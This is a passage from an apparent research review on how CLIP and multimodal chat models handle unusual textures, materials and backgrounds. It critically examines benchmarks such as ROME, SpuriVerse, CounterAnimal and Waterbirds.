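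CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the texture class for about a third of the images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes. CLIP loses only 5% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed, so it can apparently do quite well without the right texture and still be misled by a wrong one. The pattern for backgrounds was different, because most of the drop in accuracy there seemed to come from losing helpful scenery.

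The suppression test was also fairly easy. A ResNet-50 had classified most of its 800 photographs with high confidence, and there were only 16 classes. By the researchers' own measure, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture.

### Shape bias and accuracy on changed surfaces

If we treat the conflict images as a texture shift and count only the shape as correct, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 50%, LLaVA-1.5 13B 51% and InternVL-Chat 1.1 61%, even with only 16 options. Part of the shortfall comes from the images, since people asked to name the shape got only 78% right. Conflict images are also harder than most texture shifts because a texture like elephant skin points to another of the listed answers, while a knitted surface doesn't belong to any one class.

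Shape bias is also a poor predictor of accuracy on these milder changes. The 13B and 34B versions of LLaVA-NeXT have almost the same shape bias, 57.2% and 56.0%, but their accuracy on ImageNet-D's texture pictures differed by 18 points. The 13B version matched neither shape nor texture on 17% of the conflict images, compared with 26% for the 34B version. Some of those answers may just have been in the wrong format, and two models are too few to establish a rule.

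Training a model to prefer shape can lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes the original texture but mostly keeps the shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures, compared with 92.9% on ImageNet itself. Training on the repainted pictures raised the top-five score on them to 79.0% and the shape bias from 22% to 81%. But the retrained network's top-choice accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original. Training on both sets together avoided most of that loss but gave a much smaller increase in shape bias.

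Training with Stylized-ImageNet didn't raise accuracy on ImageNet-D either, although the filter may have hidden a modest benefit. The network tested was probably trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, because its ImageNet accuracy was only 2.4 points below the baseline's. Even so, a network that has learned to ignore the brushwork of thousands of paintings might have been expected to do better at recognizing objects with unusual textures, such as a freckled spatula.

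## Question-answering tests of multimodal chat models

When a multimodal chat model answers a question about an image incorrectly, the image encoder may have missed the relevant detail, the projection (the small network that converts image features for the language model) may have lost it, or the language model may have failed to use it. For errors in naming objects, most of the evidence points to the language model. There is less evidence about errors involving textures and materials, because few question-answering tests change them one at a time.

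### Recognising an object and recognising its material

In *ROME*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023) asked early chat models about objects with unlikely colours, shapes, materials, sizes or positions. For the first three, they took a database of what objects usually look like, gave each object its rarest attribute, and used the image generator DALL-E 2 to draw the result, such as a blue tyre. They then used CLIP to compare each picture with the usual and unusual descriptions, and discarded those that didn't clearly match the unusual one. Three annotators also had to agree on the object and the attribute. The final set has 1,563 pictures, 391 of which show an odd material.

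All the questions were yes-or-no. For a black clementine, a model had to answer no when asked if it was orange and yes when asked if it was black. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and a model that always answers yes would score zero. The scores in the table are percentages. mPLUG-Owl is another chat model, and ALBEF is an older model without a large language model.

| Model | Says the object is present (all pictures) | Both material answers right | Says an absent object is present (20 pictures) |
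|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 91.9 | 32.2 | 30 |
| InstructBLIP | 94.8 | 57.0 | 5 |
| LLaVA | 98.3 | 0.0 | 100 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 94.6 | 7.9 | 40 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 97.4 | 33.8 | 65 |
| ALBEF | 90.8 | 60.4 | 5 |

The high scores in the first column are weak evidence that odd materials hardly matter for recognising objects, because the question names the object. LLaVA also answered yes for all 20 objects that weren't there. InstructBLIP and ALBEF each made that mistake only once, so their high scores are more believable, but they only had to confirm a name, like the human workers on ImageNet-D.

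LLaVA's score of zero for materials is mostly due to the scoring method, which required answers to begin with "yes" or "no". Only 39% of its answers did, and it scored 4% even on a set of 100 ordinary pictures. InstructBLIP's results are more informative: it scored 77% on the ordinary pictures and 64% on the unusual ones. The unusual attributes therefore lowered its score by about 13 points, but it also made many mistakes on the ordinary pictures.

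MiniGPT-4 picked the right object from two options for 72% of ImageNet-D's material pictures, but in this test it identified the material correctly only 8% of the time. The two tests measure different abilities, and a model can name an object without being able to report what it is made of.

The way Zhou and colleagues filtered the pictures also hints at where the errors arise. CLIP scored the unusual description as the better fit for all 391 material pictures. BLIP-2, which has a similar encoder, still failed on two thirds of them. The failure therefore probably came after its encoder had registered the odd material.

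### Testing each stage separately

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for the failure directly using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on another model's internal features. They trained probes on the output of the encoder, the projection and the language model, and compared the probes' predictions with the chat model's written answers. If a probe can name the object from the encoder's features alone, those features contain enough information to identify it. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels as a check did poorly, so the original probes weren't simply memorising the training pictures.

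These are the results for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, in per cent:

| Task | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |

For dog breeds, accuracy falls by about 3 points at the projection and about 50 in the language model. The probes' training on labelled dogs, which the chat model didn't have, can explain only a small part of the gap. CLIP, with the same type of encoder and no extra training, named the right breed 84% of the time by zero-shot classification.

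Chandhok and colleagues blame the joint training of the projection and the language model. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds. A larger language model helped, but the 34-billion-parameter version still reached only 49.4%. Knitted backpacks and freckled spatulas are presumably just as rare in this training data. Chat models could easily have the same problem with them, but none of the probes tested this.

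Other studies also find information inside chat models that is missing from their answers. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on the image features of two small chat models were over 99% accurate at judging pairs of circles and counting line crossings, tasks that chat models often fail. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) gave three chat models pictures that contradict what a model would expect, then reconstructed the pictures from the image tokens in the last layer. The reconstructions were closer to the unusual picture than to its natural counterpart, so the unusual evidence had survived to that layer.

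Surface detail is an exception, because the reconstructions kept the objects and their outlines but reproduced fine textures poorly. The reconstruction method may be partly responsible. But if the texture really is degraded by that point, a better-trained language model could only partly improve results on unusual surfaces.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) hypothesizes that chat models leave visual detail unused because they turn images into names as early as they can and then work with the names instead of the picture. If so, a model that has labeled the freckled spatula a "measuring cup" may never go back to the handle and the flat end. The hypothesis also predicts that models will have trouble with anything that has no common name, which probably includes many unusual surfaces.

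The weak point is sometimes the image encoder rather than the language model. When the question was whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, probes of LLaVA-1.5's encoder were right only about 50% of the time, with chance at 25%, while the 13-billion-parameter version's written answers were right 74% of the time. Later training made up for some of the encoder's weakness on these questions.

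### Removing backgrounds and objects

Chandhok and colleagues also tested each stage on damaged pictures. With noise, blur and snow, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe fell by 6.0 points, but that of its written answers fell by only 2.8. The researchers suggest that much of the lost information had never reached the answers, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the language model repairs the damage. A small drop can mean that a model was making little use of the picture. InstructBLIP's answers, for example, lost only half a point, but they were right just 70% of the time to begin with, compared with 98% for its encoder probe.

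To test the effect of backgrounds, the researchers used photographs of everyday scenes from the large COCO collection, with object outlines from Malik and colleagues. They removed or blurred the background, or replaced the object with a silhouette. The table shows InstructBLIP's accuracy in per cent.

| Picture | Projection probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5 | 62.7 | 60.0 |
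| Black background | 90.7 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| White background | 89.2 | 70.6 | 56.1 |
| Blurred background | 92.0 | 75.8 | 64.2 |
| Silhouette, original background | 69.4 | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| Silhouette, white background | 46.9 | 24.5 | 19.4 |

A plain background improved recognition of the object from the projected features by 11 or 12 points, but InstructBLIP's answers hardly improved. The LLaVA models' answers improved by about 5 points. Malik and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP, which lost 14 points when they blanked out backgrounds. The difference is probably due to the choice of photographs. COCO scenes often contain several objects, and the task was to identify the central one, so removing the background also removed competing objects. The photographs that Malik and colleagues selected had fewer of these.

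Once an object's surface is removed, the background becomes useful for identifying it. InstructBLIP named 41.7% of silhouettes in their original scene and 19.4% on white, a difference of about 22 percentage points. The difference was almost the same at the projection, so in this case the language model seems to pass on the encoder's reliance on the background without adding much of its own. The test didn't place these objects in misleading scenes, so it can't show how often a wrong background would change the answer.

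Chandhok and colleagues conclude that chat models rely on texture more than shape, which conflicts with the models' preference for shape on the cue-conflict images. They base this on LLaVA-NeXT's score, which fell 15 points when only an object's edges remained and 2 points when they cut the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces. I don't think this comparison supports the conclusion, because an edge drawing removes colour and background along with texture, and pieces a quarter of the picture wide can still show a whole wheel or head. Burgert and colleagues' explanation, that networks use local shape, fits these results just as well.

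### Misleading cues in ordinary questions

A chat model shown a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day may answer that it is raining. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes of this kind in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.

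To check each explanation, the researchers generated 20 new pictures with Stable Diffusion. All 20 had the same right answer, but only ten contained the misleading cue. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three chat models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate when the cue was present.

With only ten pictures on each side, some cues will have passed by luck. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the cue would show a gap that large about one time in nine. That is far too rare to explain why 124 of the 194 cues passed, but a few of those 124 are probably harmless.

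The table shows some of the 15 models' scores, in per cent. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same tests.

| Model | Original misleading questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
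| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 64.0 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is a poor measure of its ability, because the questions were selected from its own errors. This selection biases the other models' scores less, yet all of them scored below chance on the original questions. They evidently share many of GPT-4o's mistakes, as the CLIP models shared the surrogates' mistakes on ImageNet-D. The gap between the last two columns exaggerates the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions also differ in other ways. The ten matching pictures without the cue would have been a better comparison.

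Backgrounds and surfaces account for a minority of the misleading cues. In 70% of the questions, the model was misled by the most eye-catching object or by objects that usually appear together. Two of the smaller categories cover background context, such as judging that a person is wet because there is a lake nearby, and texture and material, such as mistaking a scarf for a stuffed toy. Every model with results broken down by category scored under 50% on both, but the two categories together contain at most 35 questions, which is too few to tell which is harder for the models.

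When Yang and colleagues told the models to describe any misleading features and then answer without using them, accuracy on the original questions rose from 38% to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 35% to 50% for Llama 3.2 11B. The encoder receives the same picture whatever the prompt says, so at least some of these errors must arise in the language model. GPT-4o improved more, from 16% to 42%, but the questions were chosen because it had failed them, so almost any change of prompt would have helped.

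### Training against misleading cues

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models and tested them on cues that weren't in the training set. The figures are percentages averaged over five random splits.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, misleading | Qwen, misleading | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
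| Original misleading questions | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on the misleading questions. These questions used real pictures, so familiarity with the generator can't explain the gain, though it may explain the gain in the ImageNet-D training experiment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to look at the whole scene instead of relying on shortcuts.

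However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had been relying on shortcuts for ordinary questions too. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since the answer that the picture most strongly suggests is wrong in every training example. A model that learned this would do well on new misleading questions and badly on ordinary ones, which is the pattern in the table. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the cue would help to settle this. If they now answer that it isn't sunny when there is no umbrella, they have learned to avoid the obvious answer.

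Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the loss and kept most of the gain. The fine-tuning changed both the image encoder and the language model, so it is unclear which of them improved.

### Extending a new name to an edited object

Few of these tests compare chat models with people. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does, using the Novel Visual References Dataset, which has 19,176 pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones such as chairs, 30 hybrids such as a lion with feathers, and 30 invented objects. Each thing has a made-up name (the chair is a "blomwich") and edited versions, with up to 20 steps for each of 11 kinds of edit.

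Human participants saw the original with its new name next to an edited version and rated whether both could have that name, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings, three for each of 800 pairs. Five chat models answered the same question: Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This measures how readily a model extends a name, not how accurate it is on known classes. The model is shown the original and only has to accept or reject a match. A model that always answers 7 would look perfectly robust to every edit. A model that accepts a humpback whale in front of a pub as the same thing as the original whale might not recognise the whale from the second picture alone.

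The people and the models ranked the edits similarly. Ratings fell most when the editor added or removed parts, and also fell a lot when it deformed the shape. Texture changes mattered less, though GPT-4o Mini and Molmo2 were somewhat sensitive to them. New backgrounds had almost no effect on the models' ratings. Across all combinations of edit and strength, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.74 (Idefics3) to 0.92 (GPT-4o Mini).

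Part of the difference between shape and texture comes from how Tür and colleagues made the edits. For shape, a Gemini image model deformed the object, then deformed the result, and so on for up to 20 rounds, with instructions to make each change bold. For texture, the image model made a single edited picture $x_{\text{texture}}$, and a program blended it with the original $x_0$:

$$x_\ell = \left(1-\frac{\ell}{20}\right)x_0 + \frac{\ell}{20}\,x_{\text{texture}}$$

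At step 10, the texture picture is a half-strength version of one edit, while the shape picture has gone through ten successive edits. The new backgrounds also faded in gradually from a single picture. The result therefore can't show that a shape change matters more than an equally large texture change, for people or for models. The editor also made mistakes in 18 of the 100 pairs of consecutive steps that the researchers checked, either missing an edit or making an unwanted extra change.

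The comparison between models and people doesn't have this problem, since both saw the same pictures. Judged against people's ratings, the models were far too tolerant of deformed shapes and missing parts. By step 10, people's average rating for these changes was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. For texture and colour changes, the models' ratings were close to people's.

By the last step, people also rated the invented objects two points lower than the familiar ones, perhaps because they could still recognize a chair with a missing leg but didn't know which parts of an invented object were essential. The models' ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of object.

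Some of the models' tolerance is simply a tendency to agree. The researchers gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs showing two entirely different objects, and it answered 6 ("agree") for 30% of them. Each human participant saw five unrelated pairs as an attention check and disagreed every time. The researchers ran the 1,000-pair test only on Qwen2-VL, so the other models may be less prone to agree.

For some models, the ratings also poorly predict what the model would call the object. In a separate task, the models saw several captioned pictures and had to complete the caption of the edited one. For familiar objects, they often used the ordinary name instead of the new one. How often GPT-4o Mini used a new name correlated only weakly with its ratings (0.29), even though its ratings were the closest to people's. The correlation was much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.86).

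### More recent tests

The models in these studies are at least a generation behind current ones. No test seems to report texture, material and background separately for the chat models of late 2025 and 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses pictures that defy common sense, but divides its questions into object class, colour, number and relations. LLaVA-NeXT 8B, which has a CLIP encoder, scored 19% on object class and 30% on colour. These scores are much lower than the 90% or more that models scored for recognising objects in *ROME*, where they only had to say yes.

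*SABRE* (2026) comes closer, with separate sets of edits to an object's surface and to its context. Its surface edits all change the material, such as giving a plastic watering can visible fabric fibres, so it doesn't separate material from texture. People check that each edit leaves the object's shape and the objects around it unchanged, a check that many earlier edited sets lacked. The model must say whether the object has its usual surface or the new one, both before and after the edit. A model that fails might have missed the fabric or assumed that watering cans are plastic. A model can also pass without recognising that the object is a watering can.

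*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) keeps the material the same and changes the lighting or the object's shape instead. It compares chat models with people on these tasks and finds both similarities and systematic differences. This complements the other tests, because a model that can't recognise wool under different lighting is unlikely to be reliable about a knitted backpack.

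## Ordinary photographs sorted by background

CLIP models also lose accuracy on unedited photographs when the background changes, so editing tools can't be the only cause of their background failures. CounterAnimal is a collection of wildlife photographs divided into two groups by background, and most CLIP models score 9 to 24 percentage points lower on one group than on the other. But the animals in the two groups also differ, and two later analyses suggest that the background causes less than half of the gap in the models examined most closely.

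### How a CLIP model chose the backgrounds

For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) took photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They searched for animals that are ImageNet classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed wrong labels, damaged files and pictures in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half the frame. Then they labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as grass, snow, sky and human (for example, a beetle on someone's hand).

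A surrogate model decided which backgrounds to keep. It was a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, and it chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, the researchers kept that animal. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group, and the one with the lowest became the hard group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. These are some of the surrogate's scores, in per cent:

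| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6 | Grass | 70.9 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6 | Earth | 68.9 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7 | Sky | 55.5 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8 | Tree | 41.8 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9 | Hand | 17.0 |

The two groups are also called "common" and "counter". *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, says the common photographs show animals in their typical habitat. That fits polar bears on snow, but the selection rule used the surrogate's accuracy, not how often an animal appears in a setting. For example, the easy background for scorpions and centipedes is indoors, and the hard one for centipedes is grass.

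Picking the best and worst backgrounds for one model exaggerates that model's gap. The groups average about 160 and 130 photographs per animal. If the surrogate were right 60% of the time on both backgrounds, chance alone would produce a difference of more than five points nearly 40% of the time. Chance probably adds to the average gap of 30 points, but it can't explain a gap that large. Two other ViT-B/32 models, trained on different images, have gaps of about 24 points.

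This is still a much gentler use of a surrogate than in ImageNet-D. The researchers used the surrogate to choose between whole groups of photographs, and kept the ones it classified correctly.

### The gap across models and training sets

The table shows average accuracy over the 45 animals, in per cent. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the other columns.

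| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (surrogate) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
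| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. The accuracy gap between easy and hard backgrounds shrinks with model size, from 20 points for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 to under 11 for the largest model. But larger models also make fewer mistakes on the easy photographs, and models of all sizes make nearly twice as many errors on the hard backgrounds as on the easy ones. The researchers report that their conclusion also holds for effective robustness, meaning that larger models keep more accuracy on the hard backgrounds than their accuracy on the easy ones predicts. A larger model is the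 better choice for a user who wants few errors.

Training on more images made little difference. Going from 400 million LAION images to 2 billion reduced the gap by about one point for the ViT-B/16 and by less than two for the ViT-L/14. Curation had a larger effect. With the same ViT-L/14 design, models trained on the curated DataComp and DFN collections had gaps about six points smaller than the one trained on LAION-2B. On COVAR's edited photographs, however, curated data was not consistently linked to fewer background-driven errors.

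The most surprising claim is that classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels are more robust than CLIP, the reverse of the usual result on natural shifts. The comparison is fairer between models with similar scores on the easy photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on those, but the CLIP model scores 4.7 points lower on the hard ones. DataComp's ViT-L/14 is only 1.6 points behind ConvNeXt-L. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 56.6% on the hard photographs, slightly more than the 56.1% of VGG-11, an old ImageNet classifier with almost the same easy score. So CLIP's disadvantage is modest and doesn't apply to every model.

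The selection also favours the ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the hard backgrounds, just as ImageNet-A's photographs, on which CLIP had its largest advantage, were selected using a ResNet-50's mistakes. They said they wanted a test biased towards CLIP's weaknesses because they thought the existing ones were biased towards those of ImageNet models. On the project page, which has the paper's earlier title, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they advise caution about test set-ups when models have been trained on very different data, and this applies to CounterAnimal too.

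*From What to How* (2025) used a different set of misleading cues and found that CLIP was more robust to them than linear classifiers were, and that larger CLIP models did better. The study measured how well CLIP separates real members of a class from distractors that contain only a misleading cue. These distractors included known ImageNet artefacts and failures found in CLIP itself. Whether CLIP or an ordinary classifier relies more on misleading cues seems to depend on who collected the cues and with which model.

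### Two chat models

Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, both with 7-billion-parameter language models. They asked each model for the main object in the photograph and calculated the probability it assigned to each of 20 possible answers, chosen because the surrogate tended to confuse them. MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% on the easy photographs and 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%.

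Their gaps of 8 and 10 points are smaller than most CLIP models', but this is unimpressive because they miss more than half of the easy photographs. LLaVA-1.5's encoder, used as a zero-shot classifier with 1,000 options, got 86.4% of the easy photographs right. As with dog breeds, the language model apparently fails to use much of what the encoder provides. The paper also lists CLIP scores for the 20-option test, but they match the 1,000-option scores to two decimal places and were probably copied by mistake. The paper therefore offers no reliable comparison of CLIP and chat models on the same options.

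### Isolating the animal

If the background causes the gap, removing it from both groups should close the gap. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They used a segmentation model to outline every object in a photograph, then placed each object on a plain grey background, cropped the picture around it and enlarged the result. CLIP classified the cut-out that seemed most likely to be the animal.

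The researchers chose that cut-out in two ways. In the first, they took the cut-out for which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability. This isn't possible in practice, but it reduces the chance of classifying a rock or branch by mistake. In the second, they took the cut-out that five CLIP models classified with the most confidence, without using the true label. The table shows the remaining gap between the easy and hard groups, in percentage points.

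| Model and source of outlines | Label used | Label not used |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, whole photograph | – | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, HQES outlines | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, FT-Dinosaur outlines | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L, whole photograph | – | 17.0 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L, HQES outlines | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| AlphaCLIP ViT-L, FT-Dinosaur outlines | 15.3 | 17.2 |

Using the better outlines, from the segmentation model HQES, reduces the gap by 6.5 points, or 43%. The remaining 8.5 points must have another cause, such as the animals themselves or the quality of the outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs might simply be harder, by about 8 to 10 points.

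The AlphaCLIP rows are weaker evidence because this version of CLIP still receives the whole picture, with the outline as an extra input marking the region to focus on. A gap that barely changes may therefore mean that AlphaCLIP is still using the background.

For two models trained on curated images, the gap hardly changes even on grey backgrounds, so most of it has a cause other than the background. It stays near 10 points for DataComp's ViT-L/14 and near 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 starts with a gap five points larger than DataComp's, but after isolation the two gaps are about the same. This suggests that DataComp's advantage on the original photographs came from relying less on backgrounds, which supports what Wang and colleagues say about curated data.

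The results depend much more on the source of the outlines than on whether the label is used. For the ordinary CLIP model, the gaps with and without the label are within half a point of each other. FT-Dinosaur divides every picture into five regions, and its outlines fit objects less closely than those from HQES. With FT-Dinosaur, the background seems to explain only 15% of the gap. Better outlines than those from HQES might raise the background's share above 43%.

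The researchers checked their method against true outlines only on Waterbirds, a set of cut-out birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In a sample of 100 pictures, the method selected something other than the bird in five. Wild animals are probably harder to outline than pasted ones, especially a lizard on a rock or a big cat behind branches. If the outlines are worse for the hard photographs, they could preserve a gap unrelated to how recognisable the animals are.

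Cropping could have the opposite effect. It enlarges the animal as well as removing the scenery, so it would help most where the animal was small. If the animals in the hard photographs are smaller on average, part of the 6.5-point improvement comes from the enlargement. Keeping each animal at its original size on the grey background would separate the effect of enlarging the animal from the effect of removing the scenery.

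### How the animals differ between groups

The list of backgrounds suggests several reasons why the animals in the hard group might be harder to recognise. For flamingos, pelicans, black storks and bramblings, the hard background is the sky, so those photographs presumably show birds in flight. Ten of the 45 animals, including lions, cheetahs and jaguars, have trees as their hard background. Branches may hide part of the animal, and cutting the animal out of the photograph doesn't restore the hidden part.

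For both ptarmigans and Arctic foxes, the easy background is snow and the hard one is grass. Both animals are usually white in winter and brown in summer, so those photographed on grass are often a different colour from those on snow. A model that fails on the grass photographs may be failing because of the animal's colour rather than the grass.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how strongly they show a spurious cue, then compared accuracy on photographs where the cue was strong and where it was weak. If one model had a large accuracy gap for a class, other models usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.69. Models could share these gaps because they learned the same misleading cues or because photographs without the cue are harder for all models, and sorting the photographs doesn't show which explanation is right.

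### Where the wrong answers come from

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed CounterAnimal, using the attribution method they applied to COVAR. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background-driven share was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Across the whole set, 60.4% of errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

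These percentages are again shares of the errors, so background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point difference is about 10% of the 14.5-point gap, much less than the 43% from isolating the animal.

The two analyses used different models and measured different things. As with COVAR, the attribution method can't detect errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. Water ouzels are a likely example, since their easy background is water and their hard one is ground. Isolating the animal can detect this effect because it removes the water from the easy photographs too. The similar shares of background-driven errors are good evidence that the hard backgrounds don't often lead models to a wrong answer, but not that backgrounds have little effect.

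The result also depends on how the foreground is outlined, because an outline can include objects near the animal. For dung beetles, cicadas and whiptail lizards, the hard background is a person, presumably often a hand. If the outline includes the hand, an error caused by the hand counts as a foreground error. Agarwal and colleagues show some CounterAnimal outlines that look accurate, but they measured accuracy only on ImageNet photographs. It would be fairly easy to check the outlines systematically for these three animals.

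Wang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to either reanalysis. They could point out that ImageNet classifiers lose less on the same photographs, which shouldn't happen if the hard group were equally harder for every model. This argument is reasonable, but the surrogate's choice of backgrounds could produce the same result. ImageNet-trained models that are about as accurate as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the easy photographs lose around 10 points on the hard ones, close to the 8.5-point gap that remains for CLIP on grey backgrounds. So perhaps 8 to 10 points of CLIP's gap come from harder animals, and the rest from backgrounds that CLIP in particular relies on.

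### The same birds on land and water

Waterbirds avoids the problem of different animals by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. A model only has to decide whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, report these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP, in per cent:

| Bird | On water | On land |
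|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

The mismatched background lowers accuracy by about 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds. The test is well suited to exposing reliance on the background because the background hints directly at one of only two answers. The results are weaker evidence of how models choose among 1,000 classes, where a water background alone can't distinguish a pelican from a flamingo.

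Isolating the bird nearly solves the problem when the right cut-out is chosen. Rubinstein and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when they used the label to choose the cut-out, and to 96.7% with the true outlines. Without the label it reached only 86.8%, so finding the right object automatically is still difficult. For the smaller CLIP ResNet-50, the same measure of accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.5% with the label.

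They also isolated the objects in ImageNet-D's background pictures. CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy rose from 17.6% to 68.0% with the label and to 60.4% without it. (ViT-L/14 was a surrogate for that test set and should score zero, so their set-up must differ from the original.) This is stronger evidence that backgrounds mislead CLIP on ImageNet-D than the retrieved photographs were. But ImageNet-D consists of pictures that CLIP models got wrong, and almost any change to such pictures would correct some of the answers. To see how much of the improvement is specific to these backgrounds, one would have to try cropping and grey backgrounds on ordinary misclassified photographs.

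### Choosing between sorted and edited photographs

Sorted photographs are more realistic than edited ones and have no generator artefacts, but pose, distance, season and whatever hides the animal change along with the background. Editing a photograph keeps these fixed if the editor works. CLIP loses accuracy in both designs when the scene changes. Image synthesis can't explain the losses on sorted photographs, nor can differences between animals explain those on Waterbirds.

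*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal's photographs to make reliance on the background easier to see. It trains a classifier on pairs of similar animals, each shown against only one background, such as one bird on snow and another on grass. Most of the test photographs show an animal against the other's background, so a classifier that learned only "snow" or "grass" would get them wrong. For ptarmigans and prairie chickens, though, swapping the backgrounds doesn't remove the effect of season, because a classifier that learned "white bird" instead of "snow" would also fail on a brown ptarmigan in summer grass.

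## Effects of training data and model size

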